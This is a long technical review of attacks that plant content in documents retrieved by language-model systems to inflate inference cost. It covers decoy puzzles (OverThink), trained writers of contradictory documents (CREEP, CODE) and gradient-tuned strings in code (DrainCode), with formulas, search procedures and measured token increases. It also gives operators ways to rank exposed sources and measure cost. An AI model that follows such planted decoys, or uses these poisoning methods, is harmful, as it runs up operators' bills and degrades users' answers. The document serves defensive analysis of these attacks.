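Yin and colleagues conclude that studies which bypass retrieval and reranking substantially overstate the danger. The overstatement is clearest for the fixed instruction, which made the product description less relevant to the query and so lowered its ranking. But one of the attacks refined by a language model did better in the full system than with guaranteed retrieval (53.5% against 49.5%), because its text repeated the query. The gradient-based strings mostly failed at the reranker, and had little effect even when retrieval was guaranteed.

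For cost attacks, the share that reached the generator is more relevant than the share that won a recommendation. The increases Kumar and colleagues measured assume the page is retrieved, so an operator should combine them with its own system's retrieval rate. Their general-purpose template is the same on every page, so it might lose rank as the fixed instruction did.

The 80% retrieval figure comes from attacks that started with product pages already ranked in the top ten, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a new document will be retrieved. The generic decoy problem in the study by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, started with no relevance. The tests behind the 80% figure also covered only product search and used the small model Qwen3-8B as both reranker and generator.

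### Ranking a system's sources

An operator can use its own retrieval logs to decide which sources to protect first:

1. List every source whose text can reach a model call. Include sources that only a reranker or a query-rewriting model reads, because those calls cost money too.
2. For each source, write down the least trusted person who can add or change text, and whether anyone checks the change before the system uses it.
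3. Take a representative sample of real queries and count how many retrieve text from each source. Then find the single document that the most queries retrieve. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov call this share a page's recurrence: the number of queries that retrieve the page, divided by the number of queries in the sample.
4. If outsiders can add new documents, test that separately. Past logs show how far existing documents reach, but an attacker would write a new one to match common queries. The operator can add harmless documents written this way to a private copy of the index and count how many queries retrieve them.
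5. Group the sources by who can write to them, starting with outsiders, and sort each group by the reach of its most-retrieved document.

Suppose a service answers 100,000 queries a day, and each inflated answer costs an extra 6.55 cents, as before. Its ranking might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | Queries reached by the whole source | Queries reached by one document | Possible added cost per day |
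|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public forum | Anyone | 18% | 6% | $393 |
| Support tickets | Any customer | 9% | 2% | $131 |
| Open web | Anyone | 25% | 0.5% | $33 |
| Remote search service | Its supplier | 12% | 12%, since the supplier controls every result | $786 |
| Product manuals | Staff | 70% | 8% | $524 |

The open web reaches more queries than the forum, but a single popular forum thread reaches twelve times as many queries as any one web page. The operator might start by excluding new comments on that thread until someone checks them. The remote service could cause the largest loss, but an attacker would first have to take it over or work for the supplier. The operator needs to measure the affected sources again if it later connects a second forum or lets customers edit the manuals.

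## Decoy problems hidden in retrieved pages

The inference cost that a poisoned page adds depends on how many queries it affects and how much its contents add to each one. Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack adds cost with a decoy problem, as in the earlier example about the first human on Mars.

### The attacker's objective

Let *q* be the user's question, *z* the original page and *z′* an altered version of it. R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens the model generates, and A(q, z) is its answer. R varies from run to run, so the attacker tries to raise its average, E[R]. The best altered page is

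z* = argmax E[R(q, z′)], subject to A(q, z′) ≈ A(q, z) and G(z′) = G(z)

"Argmax" picks the version of *z′* that makes the average largest. The condition on A requires the answer to stay much the same and not mention the planted text. G is a guardrail, a program that screens text for attacks, and it must classify the altered page the same way as the original. This condition is easy to meet because the decoy is a harmless puzzle. None of the guardrails Kumar and colleagues tested flagged the attack, and the latest version of their paper omits this condition.

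The formula has no term for retrieval. It assumes that the model is already reading the page.

### Why simple puzzles use the most tokens

To choose a decoy, Kumar and colleagues gave six kinds of problem to three reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 and counted the reasoning tokens:

| Problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
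| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (grid puzzles) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum physics | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

A Markov decision process describes a system that moves between states and receives a reward at each step. Solving the decoy requires computing the long-run value of each state, which takes a lot of repetitive arithmetic.

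The problems people find hardest don't use the most tokens. An ordinary Sudoku took more than twice as many as an Olympiad problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from backtracking, in which a model finds a mistake, returns to the last correct step and tries again. In a Sudoku, the model can check every number against its row, column and box, so it keeps finding mistakes to correct. An Olympiad proof offers fewer such checks, so the model has less to guide a long search. This explanation fits the table, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test it separately. Token use also varies by model, and DeepSeek-R1 used twice as many tokens as o1 on the Olympiad problems.

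At $10 per million output tokens, the average Sudoku would cost 21 cents.

### Searching for costlier versions

A model can use far more tokens on one problem than on another of the same kind, so an attacker can benefit from searching for problems that use the most. Search methods that use a model's gradients need a specific target output, and "a long chain of reasoning" is too general to serve as one. Kumar and colleagues therefore wrote ICL-Evolve, a procedure that only needs to send text to the model and count the tokens it returns.

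The procedure runs each decoy in a small starting set several times, with a stand-in question and page. Each decoy's score is the average logarithm of the token count across its runs, so that a single very long run doesn't dominate. A second language model then reads some of the better decoys and writes new variants, which the procedure scores and adds to the set. After several rounds, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring decoy. The procedure must divide its runs between retesting good decoys and trying new ones, a trade-off known as a multi-armed bandit problem.

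On o1, the search raised the average number of reasoning tokens from 7,313 to 13,555. When it didn't start from the hand-written decoy, however, it increased reasoning by a factor of only 1.47. An attacker also has to pay for the test runs, many of them long, but only once.

### Generic and page-specific decoys

A generic decoy is a single block of text that the attacker can paste into any page without knowing what users will ask. A page-specific decoy uses the page's own subject and makes facts that the reader needs appear to depend on solving the problem. Writing one takes more work, but a filter that removes it may also remove information the model needs. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on five FreshQA questions, using a Markov decision process as the decoy:

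| Average reasoning tokens | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 751 | 711 |
| Page-specific decoy | 1,711 | 1,868 |
| Page-specific decoy after search | 5,850 | 6,980 |
| Generic decoy | 7,313 | 2,872 |
| Generic decoy after search | 13,555 | 7,489 |

The generic decoy raised inference costs more than the page-specific one in every comparison, although the difference on DeepSeek-R1 was small after the search. Kumar and colleagues conclude that page-specific decoys are worth the effort only on pages that many users' queries will retrieve. Page-specific decoys might also rank higher in search results because they repeat the page's subject, but the researchers didn't test this.

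Cruder methods did worse. Rewriting the page to be vaguer reduced o1's reasoning tokens from 922 to 717. A plain decoy raised them to 6,110, but only two of the five answers were correct, and the decoy often showed up in them. The full attack avoids this by adding instructions to answer the user normally and reflect the decoy's result only in a small way, such as an added word. An odd word in an otherwise normal answer may therefore be a sign of the attack.

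### Results on nine models

Kumar and colleagues used the generic, hand-written decoy in their largest test because they could not afford to run the search at that scale. They tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier: OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, and reasoning models from Grok and Mistral.

The questions came from three datasets. The 100 from FreshQA were factual, and each came with Wikipedia text that brought the prompt to between 7,000 and 9,000 tokens. The 100 from SQuAD each came with a passage of about 120 tokens. The 150 from MuSR came with stories of about 900 tokens and required deduction, such as working out who committed a murder. Each model answered every question with the original text and again with the decoy added. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand.

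The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens that the decoy added, followed by the multiple that Kumar and colleagues report.

| Model | Added on FreshQA | Multiple | Added on SQuAD | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 9,630 | 11 | 11,300 | 27 |
| o1 | 6,580 | 13 | 7,280 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,370 | 13 | 5,960 | 39 |
| o4-mini | 3,290 | 9 | 3,210 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 3,050 | 6 | 2,790 | 20 |
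| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,640 | 6 | 4,230 | 20 |
| Mistral | 2,550 | 3 | 3,230 | 13 |
| o3-mini | 1,620 | 4 | 4,760 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,370 | 5 | 2,730 | 20 |

(The original table appears to swap o4-mini's two baselines. The figures here assume that it does, which makes them agree with the multiples.)

For o1, the decoy added about 330 tokens to the prompt, so each planted token produced 20 or more reasoning tokens.

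The decoys had little effect on accuracy in most tests. Accuracy on FreshQA changed by no more than five percentage points for any model. On SQuAD it changed by at most one point, except for Grok, which fell from 100% to 90%. The changes were larger on MuSR, where Claude 3.7 dropped from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 36% to 46% on questions about where people would look for objects. Some of this is probably chance, because each category had so few questions. Very few answers mentioned the decoy. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score for keeping to the user's question, 93% on the murder mysteries.

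### Why the multiples mislead

The 46-fold figure, which Kumar and colleagues put in their introduction, has drawn the most attention. It is for a model that normally needs very little reasoning. If a model uses *B* reasoning tokens without the attack and the decoy adds *D*, the multiple is 1 + D/B, so a small *B* makes the multiple large even when *D* is not unusually large.

On o1, the decoy increased token use 13-fold on FreshQA and 46-fold on SQuAD. This difference comes almost entirely from the baselines, which were 570 tokens for FreshQA and 160 for SQuAD. The decoy added similar amounts to both, about 6,600 and 7,300 tokens. With a 570-token baseline, the increase on SQuAD would have been about 14-fold.

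GPT-5's multiple is more than three times as high on SQuAD as on FreshQA, even though the decoy added fewer tokens on SQuAD. Similarly, Grok has only the fifth-highest multiple on SQuAD, although the attack added more tokens to it than to any other model.

The number of added tokens also varies less across tasks, at least on o1. The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on FreshQA, SQuAD and all three kinds of MuSR question, as expected, since it requires the same work whatever the user asks. Other models were less consistent. DeepSeek-R1 added more than 4,000 tokens on SQuAD but at most 330 on MuSR, which suggests that it usually skipped the decoy on MuSR.

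The bill shows the same effect. At the prices in the earlier worked example ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), o1's token counts would give these costs:

| | FreshQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without the attack | 2.1 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Cost with the attack | 8.7 cents | 7.6 cents |
| Added cost | 6.6 cents | 7.4 cents |
| Increase in the bill | 4.2 times | 34 times |

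FreshQA is probably closer to a working RAG system, which usually puts several passages in each prompt. The bill for an affected query on such a system would rise about fourfold, not 46-fold.

The baseline is also hard to measure. For o1 on FreshQA questions, Kumar and colleagues report averages of 922, 751 and 570 reasoning tokens in three experiments. An attack that used 7,313 tokens would have a multiple of 7.9, 9.7 or 12.8, depending on the baseline. Kumar and colleagues also report multiples of 4.8 before the search and 5.9 after it for the page-specific decoys on DeepSeek-R1, but their token counts give 2.6 and 9.8.

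The same token counts can give different multiples, depending on how researchers average them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, who tested contradictory documents instead of decoys, report results from both common methods. For GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, dividing the average token count under attack by the normal average gives 7.55, while averaging the ratios for each question gives 13.2. The second method gives great weight to questions that normally need almost no reasoning, which contribute little to the bill.

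An operator can estimate the cost of an attack by multiplying the tokens added per query by the output price and the number of affected queries. In the previous section's example, one forum thread reached 6,000 of 100,000 daily queries. If the attack added 3,050 reasoning tokens to each, as it did for GPT-5 on FreshQA, it would cost the operator an extra $183 a day at $10 per million output tokens.

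### Attacking one model with a decoy made for another

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether decoys developed on one model work on another. The figures are multiples of normal reasoning tokens:

| Developed on | Used on o1 | Used on o1-mini | Used on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.9 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

Decoys increased the amount of reasoning in every combination of source and target model, and those prepared on o1 worked slightly better on DeepSeek-R1 than decoys prepared on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Because DeepSeek-R1 has public weights, an attacker could have prepared a decoy on a private copy and used it against o1 without sending OpenAI any test queries. However, decoys prepared on o1-mini lost most of their effect on o1, even though OpenAI made both models.

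An earlier version of the paper reports using only five questions for the transfer tests. The latest version reports fifty, but the transfer figures are identical, so the larger number may not apply to them. In the earlier version, the comparison of generic and page-specific decoys also used only five questions.

### The trial on ChatGPT

Kumar and colleagues also tried the attack on ChatGPT's public interface. They uploaded a document about Mars landings and asked who was the first person to land there. With the original document, ChatGPT reasoned for 11 seconds and explained that nobody had. With a decoy in the document, it took 93 seconds and gave the same explanation, plus an unrelated "true".

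The ChatGPT demonstration shows that the attack could affect a finished product, not only a model that researchers called directly. However, it was a single demonstration, and response times also depend on how busy the service is. The user supplied the document, so ChatGPT didn't have to find it in a search.

None of the main experiments tested retrieval either, and the retrieval rates in the previous section suggest that a generic decoy may often fail to reach the model. Even a decoy that is retrieved may not increase token consumption much. Liu and colleagues also tested decoy documents adapted for retrieval. In one HotpotQA test, the system retrieved them for 99% of questions, but the token consumption ratio was only 1.37. The ratio was 2.43 in the same test for documents that contradicted the facts the model needed.

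### Images

A retrieved page can also contain pictures. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-5 photographs of a cat and an apple, then versions with visual changes such as added labels, added facts or a different art style. When they asked what they should know about a cat, reasoning rose from 704 tokens to 1,408. For the apple, it rose from 576 to 1,664. Each increase would cost about a cent at $10 per million tokens. The answer about the cat also changed from advice on care to facts about its bones and muscles, so the pictures met the requirement of an unchanged answer less well than text did.

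### When models ignore the decoy

A model can recognize a decoy as out of place. Kumar and colleagues compared several decoy wordings on a murder mystery from MuSR. In one run, the model judged the decoy task inappropriate and worked from the story alone. A more complicated decoy also failed, because the model decided that the calculation was too long and assumed a result. In a third run, the model's reasoning described the prompt as strange, but the model solved the decoy anyway, so a model that notices something odd may still use the extra tokens.

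Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtendAttack*, found a sharper difference between models. They added an OverThink decoy to programming tasks from the standard tests HumanEval and BigCodeBench and measured total output length.

| Model | HumanEval tokens | HumanEval accuracy | BigCodeBench tokens | BigCodeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 769 → 951 | 97.6% → 97.0% | 1,590 → 1,971 | 62.7% → 62.7% |
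| o3-mini | 839 → 9,200 | 97.0% → 95.7% | 1,496 → 9,467 | 71.3% → 59.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 2,823 → 8,988 | 97.0% → 73.8% | 4,535 → 12,818 | 63.3% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,413 → 7,540 | 97.6% → 65.9% | 5,290 → 10,338 | 64.7% → 22.0% |

The strongest model, o3, mostly dismissed the decoy. The smaller o3-mini worked through it, and the two open models often lost track of the user's task. Such an attack raises inference costs, but it ruins so many answers that users would soon complain.

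Zhu and colleagues conclude that capable models neutralize fixed decoys, but the evidence is mixed. In their printed example, the decoy makes up the supposed retrieved context for a programming task, so it is easy to recognize as irrelevant. Kumar and colleagues placed their decoys next to text that the model needed, and GPT-5, which came out after o3, still used about 3,000 extra tokens per question. The text around a decoy may matter as much as the model's ability.

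Zhu and colleagues' own attack supports this idea. It encodes some of the letters in a request as numbers, which the model has to decode. The attack raised o3's output on HumanEval from 769 tokens to 2,153 without lowering its accuracy. They tested it on users' prompts but say that an attacker could encode parts of a web page the same way. But a page full of encoded letters would look strange to human readers, and a simple pattern search could find a known format.

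Decoys can also work on some runs and fail on others. *BadThink* (2025) tested an OverThink decoy on mathematics problems, using a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning exceeded twice its normal median length in only 20% of runs and almost never passed 3,000 tokens. Both this paper and the one by Zhu and colleagues use OverThink as a baseline to outperform, so the researchers had little reason to tune the decoy for the models they tested. Still, an average can hide this kind of variation. GPT-5's average of 3,050 added tokens might mean a moderate increase on every question, or 6,100 on half of them and none on the rest.

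### Tests on 2026 models

The latest version of the OverThink paper includes a few newer systems, among them Claude Fable 5, which used about 3,900 tokens under attack. Kumar and colleagues don't give its normal token count, so the increase is unknown, but it can't be more than that total. Even that would be well below the increase on o1, though within the range of the other 2025 models.

They also tested coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code. They built 90 ordinary tasks and 90 with decoys, divided equally between README files, code and skill files, which hold instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The tasks were small Python projects, such as a blackjack game. The agents solved the decoy sometimes by reasoning and sometimes by writing a script. A script could make a decoy much cheaper, because the computer does the repetitive arithmetic instead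 of the model. The operator would still pay for the tokens in the script, for running it and for any further model call that reads the result.

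## Contradictory documents written to be retrieved

A decoy problem has little to do with what users ask, so search systems seldom retrieve it and a capable model may ignore it. An attacker can instead write a document that disputes the facts behind the correct answer. This document is on topic, so it can rank well, and the model has to work out whether its claims are true.

CREEP (Computational Resource Exhaustion via External Poisoning), a method Liu and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a language model to write such documents. For each target query, the model receives the query and the system's normal answer, then writes one document meant to make the system use more computation on that query.

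### What the document has to achieve

The system must retrieve the document for the target query, the model must then use more tokens than usual, and the answer must stay correct with no visible sign of tampering. Liu and colleagues combine these three requirements in a single score:

reward = retrieved × (purity + 0.3) × (T\* / T)

"Retrieved" is 1 if the system fetches the document and 0 if it doesn't. T\* is the number of output tokens with the document in place, and T is the number without it. Purity is the average of two scores that a judge model assigns. The first is 1 if the answer stays correct, and the second is 1 if the output shows no trace of an attack, such as irrelevant material or strange formatting. Otherwise, each is 0.

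A document that triples the output scores 3.9 if it passes both of the judge's tests, 2.4 if it passes one and 0.9 if it fails both. A document that fails both can still score 3.9 by multiplying the output by 13, so some attacks that users would notice still score well. Liu and colleagues added the 0.3 to the formula so that the writer could learn from such partial successes. They tried values from 0 to 1.1, and token use rose most at 0.3, although answer quality was slightly better at 0.2.

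### Decoys, contradictions and free choice

The writer follows one of three strategies. For decoys, the researchers collected multi-step problems, had DeepSeek-R1 solve them, and kept the ones that took the most tokens. The writer then includes one of these problems in a text about the query's subject.

To create contradictions, the writer makes plausible statements that conflict with the facts behind the correct answer. In the paper's example, a user asks about Tuesday's weather, and the system retrieves a genuine forecast of sun and a planted forecast of cloud.

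Under free choice, which the paper calls task-oriented manipulation, the writer receives only the three requirements and picks its own method. The writer can apply each strategy by altering a document the system already retrieves for the query or by writing a new one, which makes six variants.

### Training the writer

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write the documents. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of text that score well. They adapted Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that compares each document with others the model wrote for the same query in the same round.

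This comparison can mislead when a whole round is poor. If three documents score 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2, the last is above the average of 0.8, so training encourages more like it even though it is a weak attack. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the three best documents found so far and included their scores in the average. If those had scored 3, 3.5 and 4, the average would be 2.15, and training would discourage all three new documents. They also added a penalty that keeps the writer from drifting too far from its original style and collapsing into repetitive text.

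On Natural Questions, training raised the retrieval rate of new contradictory documents from 83% to 92%, and their average token consumption ratio from 1.81 to 2.52. For documents that the writer altered under free choice, retrieval rose from 19% to 86%, but the ratio reached only 1.19. Training did not increase the token consumption of altered decoys. Liu and colleagues compared the trained writer with an untrained one, not with one trained without the memory, so it is unclear how much the memory contributed.

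Each training attempt requires adding a document to the collection and running the query again. On the live web, an attacker would have to publish every draft and wait for a search engine to index it. Training on a private copy of a similar system would be easier, and the results seem to transfer. The contradiction writer trained on Natural Questions reached a ratio of 2.65 on HotpotQA, compared with 1.94 for the one trained on HotpotQA.

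### Why conflicting evidence costs tokens

When two sources disagree, the model has to compare them, look for an explanation and choose an answer. Reasoning models often keep reasoning well after they have found a good resolution. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to write explanations that reconcile contradictory statements. In two of its examples, Qwen 3.5 models had a workable explanation after about 6 or 7% of their output, then used the rest to redraft it, consider alternatives and check it again.

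Extra text alone doesn't have this effect. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models solved mathematics problems with irrelevant material in their context. Qwen3-32B briefly noted that the material was irrelevant, and its reasoning was shorter than without it. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found that models used more reasoning tokens and answered less accurately when the unhelpful text was more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't produce longer outputs. A limit on document length would therefore do little against a contradiction, which can fit in one sentence.

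Similarity can't be the whole explanation either. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote helpful, irrelevant and misleading snippets for each of 6,828 science questions. All three kinds were on the question's topic and averaged 34 to 37 tokens. With reasoning switched on, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, gave much longer responses to the misleading snippets than to the others. The researchers suggest that the models were trying to reconcile conflicting cues.

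Reading one misleading snippet also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 96% to 77–80%, but accuracy fell only to 93% when the model read a helpful snippet as well. An attacker who wants the answer to stay correct therefore benefits when the system also retrieves good evidence.

Flawed questions have a similar effect on length. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that lacked a necessary premise. Reasoning models' responses became much longer, while models not trained specifically for reasoning quickly identified the problem. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), responses that pointed out a faulty premise unprompted were 3.9 times the normal length for o3-mini and 2.7 times for DeepSeek-R1. Both studies put the flaw in the question rather than in a retrieved document, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

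### Contradictions compared with decoys

Liu and colleagues tested CREEP on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They drew 300 queries from each dataset, 100 each for training, validation and testing. The Contriever embedding model retrieved five documents per query, and they prompted the system to answer in at most three sentences. The table gives the average token consumption ratio on qwen-turbo with trained writers. This average includes the queries for which the system didn't retrieve the planted document.

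| Planted document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contradiction | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.66 |
| Altered to add a contradiction | 1.75 | 2.41 | 1.81 |
| New decoy | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| Altered to add a decoy | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| New, free choice | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Altered, free choice | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

Contradictions raised token use more than the matching kind of decoy on every question set, and on the other three models too. Retrieval accounts for part of the difference, because the system fetched 92% of the new contradictions on Natural Questions but only 48% of the new decoys. However, contradictions also raised token use more than decoys once retrieved.

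False documents can raise costs even when they weren't designed to. PoisonedRAG, which is designed only to produce a wrong answer, had an average ratio of 1.53 on MS MARCO with a retrieval rate of 51%. That implies a ratio of about 2.0 for the queries that retrieved its documents, the same as for CREEP's new contradictions on that question set. An operator who removes false documents to protect accuracy may therefore also save some money.

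### Checking the 13-fold increase

The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 13.12-fold, a success rate above 90% and no harm to the answer. The 13.12-fold increase came from a test of new contradictions on GPT-5, using Natural Questions, in which the system retrieved the documents for 85% of queries. The rates above 90% came from qwen-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4, where the increases were 2.52-fold and 2.22-fold.

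The paper also weights its figures by retrieval, which makes them hard to read. If W is the weighted ratio and R is the retrieval rate, rearranging the earlier formula gives g, the average ratio when retrieval succeeds:

g = (W − (1 − R)) / R

For GPT-5, this is (13.12 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 15.3. The scores for keeping the answer and for leaving no trace are shares of all queries, so dividing them by R gives the shares among retrieved documents. This changes GPT-5's weighted scores from 64% and 21.25% to 75% and 25%.

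| Model | Retrieval rate | Weighted ratio | Ratio when retrieved | Kept the answer when retrieved | Left no trace when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen-turbo | 92% | 2.52 | 2.7 | 84% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 13.12 | 15.3 | 75% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 2.22 | 2.3 | 64% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 1.90 | 2.0 | 51% | 34% |

When the attack reached GPT-5, it was therefore more expensive than the headline figure, but much less stealthy. At most a quarter of the documents retrieved for that model both kept the answer correct and left no trace. On DeepSeek-R1, about half of the retrieved documents led the system to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that contradictions give up some stealth, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. They don't report the ratio separately for attacks that went unnoticed, so it could be lower than 15.3 for those attacks.

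Other variants may worry an operator more. The next table gives the same measures for GPT-5 alone.

| Planted document | Retrieval rate | Ratio when retrieved | Kept the answer when retrieved | Left no trace when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New contradiction | 85% | 15.3 | 75% | 25% |
| Altered to add a contradiction | 56% | 18.6 | 91% | 29% |
| New decoy | 43% | 8.9 | 98% | 33% |
| New, free choice | 82% | 9.0 | 94% | 83% |

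On GPT-5, the free-choice documents increased output ninefold and usually left a clean, correct answer, so they came closest in these tests to an attack that nobody would notice. But they raised token use by less than 30% on the other three models, so the result may be specific to GPT-5.

Documents altered under free choice had a retrieval rate of 86% with qwen-turbo and about 50% with the other three models, even though all four used the same retriever, which doesn't depend on the model that answers. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The writer is given the victim's original answer, so it may have written different documents for each model.

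These rates also cover only the target queries, each of which had its own document, so they don't measure how much of a service's traffic the attack would affect.

### How many tokens a contradiction adds

Liu and colleagues give no absolute token counts, so their ratios can't be converted into dollar costs. At $10 per million output tokens, a 13.12-fold increase would add about 1.2 cents per query if GPT-5 normally used 100 output tokens, and about 12 cents if it normally used 1,000. Liu and colleagues attribute the high ratio to extended reasoning by a model that usually gives short answers, which suggests a small baseline.

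Zhang, Jia and colleagues report token counts for CODE, their attack using contradictory documents. They tested it on 400 questions with numerical answers, 200 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several steps. The retriever found the planted document every time. The table shows average reasoning tokens without and with the attack.

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
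| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 | 970 → 5,164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 | 638 → 8,721 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 | 1,276 → 10,275 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 | 2,274 → 12,525 |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 | 3,270 → 70,575 |

On GPT-5.1, the contradictions added about 2,900 tokens per question on HotpotQA and 4,200 on MuSiQue, or 3 to 4 cents at the same price. An OverThink decoy added 3,050 tokens on GPT-5 in the FreshQA test described earlier. The models and questions differ, but a contradiction doesn't seem to add far more tokens than a decoy that the model has worked through. Its main advantage may be that models work through it more often.

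GPT-5.1 also used more than twice its normal reasoning on 97.5% of the HotpotQA questions and more than ten times on 51%, so a few extreme cases don't explain the average increase.

CODE made DeepSeek-R1 use about 21 times its normal reasoning tokens on HotpotQA, while CREEP only doubled output on Natural Questions. CODE's larger effect could be partly because it tests successive versions of each document against the target model, whereas CREEP's writer had not been trained on the test queries. CODE's documents also contain a more deliberate conflict, in which the evidence contradicts an earlier general statement about it. The prompt in these tests included an instruction to reason from the documents and then check the answer against the model's own knowledge, which may have lengthened the reasoning further.

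Contradiction caused most of the extra reasoning in CODE, and changes of style added a smaller amount in most models. On DeepSeek-V3.2, three conflicting pieces of evidence raised reasoning from 1,549 to 7,446 tokens. A fourth raised it to 8,460 but lowered accuracy from 89% to 82%.

All five models were more accurate under attack than without it on both question sets. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 72% to 81% on HotpotQA. This is probably because one of the conflicting claims in each document includes a reference figure, which appears to be the correct answer. An attacker could do the same only for questions whose answers they already knew. An operator who tracked only accuracy might mistake such an attack for an improvement.

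### Conflicts that the model doesn't check

A contradiction raises costs only if the model investigates it. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested search agents on 100 tasks whose answers they had to piece together from business records, such as shipping logs and certificates. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking report that stated a false answer directly. With the false report, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 12%. It retrieved at least one genuine record in every task but often accepted the false report without checking it against enough of the genuine records.

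Much of the difference from CREEP probably arises because no single genuine record in these tasks gave the correct answer, so the false report offered a shortcut. When the researchers replaced some of the records with a true report that stated the answer directly, accuracy under attack rose to 63%. GPT-5.4 also adopted the false claim more often when it appeared in a trade publication (84% of the tasks the model could otherwise solve) than when it appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post (54%).

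An operator can instruct the model to verify what it reads, but this may raise inference costs again. In the same tests, a general instruction to verify evidence raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 28%, and more specific instructions to check summaries against records raised it to 64–67%. Such checks take extra searches or reasoning, so a system that handles false documents more carefully could also use more tokens when it retrieves them. An operator who adds such an instruction should measure token use as well as accuracy.

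### Honest disagreement has the same effect

Sources also conflict when there is no attack. Two agencies may publish different population figures because they draw a city's boundary differently, and a model that retrieves both has to work out why they differ. CODE's documents imitate this by attributing their conflicting figures to different counting rules, so a reviewer who read one might see only an ordinary dispute over definitions.

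Little research has measured how much honest disagreement between documents adds to the cost of a working system. The closest evidence comes from the study by Zhao and colleagues, whose misleading snippets weren't designed to use up tokens but were still false. An operator could measure the cost on its own traffic with a test from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024). The system answers a factual question once for each retrieved document, and the question counts as having conflicting evidence if the answers differ. With five documents per query, this takes five extra model calls, so it suits a sample of past queries better than live use. Comparing normal token use on conflicting and non-conflicting questions would show how much of an increase to expect without an attack.

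Liu and colleagues tested no defenses against CREEP. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried filtering out untrustworthy passages and prompting models to reason more briefly. These defenses reduced the extra reasoning CODE caused on every model, but in the best result, on GPT-5.1, reasoning was still 2.13 times its normal length.

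## Retrieved code that keeps a model generating

Decoy problems and contradictory documents raise costs by making a model reason longer. Attacks on coding assistants can exploit a different weakness, which is that the model can keep writing after it has produced correct code. DrainCode, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ASE software engineering conference in November 2025, plants a short string in code that an assistant retrieves. The string does nothing when the code runs, but it makes the model less likely to stop generating. The extra tokens appear in the visible output rather than in hidden reasoning.

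### The attacker's objective

The attacker starts with an ordinary snippet, such as a few functions from a public repository, and inserts the string, for example in a comment. A search procedure then replaces the string's tokens a few at a time, using the model's gradients to find replacements that lower this score:

average P(end) − λ × ‖H‖\*, subject to D(P_clean ‖ P_poisoned) ≤ ε

P(end) is the probability the model assigns to the end-of-sequence token at each position in its output. If this probability were always 1 in 300, the model would have about a 3% chance of writing 1,024 tokens without stopping. At 1 in 3,000, the chance would be 71%. In practice the probability is high only at natural stopping points, such as the end of a function, so the string has to lower it mainly at those points.

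Each row of the matrix H holds one output token's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. ‖H‖\* is the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which is larger when the rows point in different directions. Two identical rows of length 1 give a norm of 1.41, while two perpendicular rows of length 1 give 2. Rewarding a large norm pushes the model toward more varied text and away from the short output it would normally write. The weight λ sets how much this reward counts.

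D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the string changes the model's token probabilities and is zero if they stay the same. Keeping it below ε is meant to keep the rest of the output nearly the same, so that the code still works. The limit does not apply to the positions that the string is supposed to affect, since it would otherwise prevent the attack.

### Guessing the query

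The string's effect depends on the whole prompt, including the developer's unfinished code, which the attacker hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues therefore have a language model read each snippet and write code that a developer might be working on when the assistant retrieves that snippet. They tune the string using this code in place of the real query.

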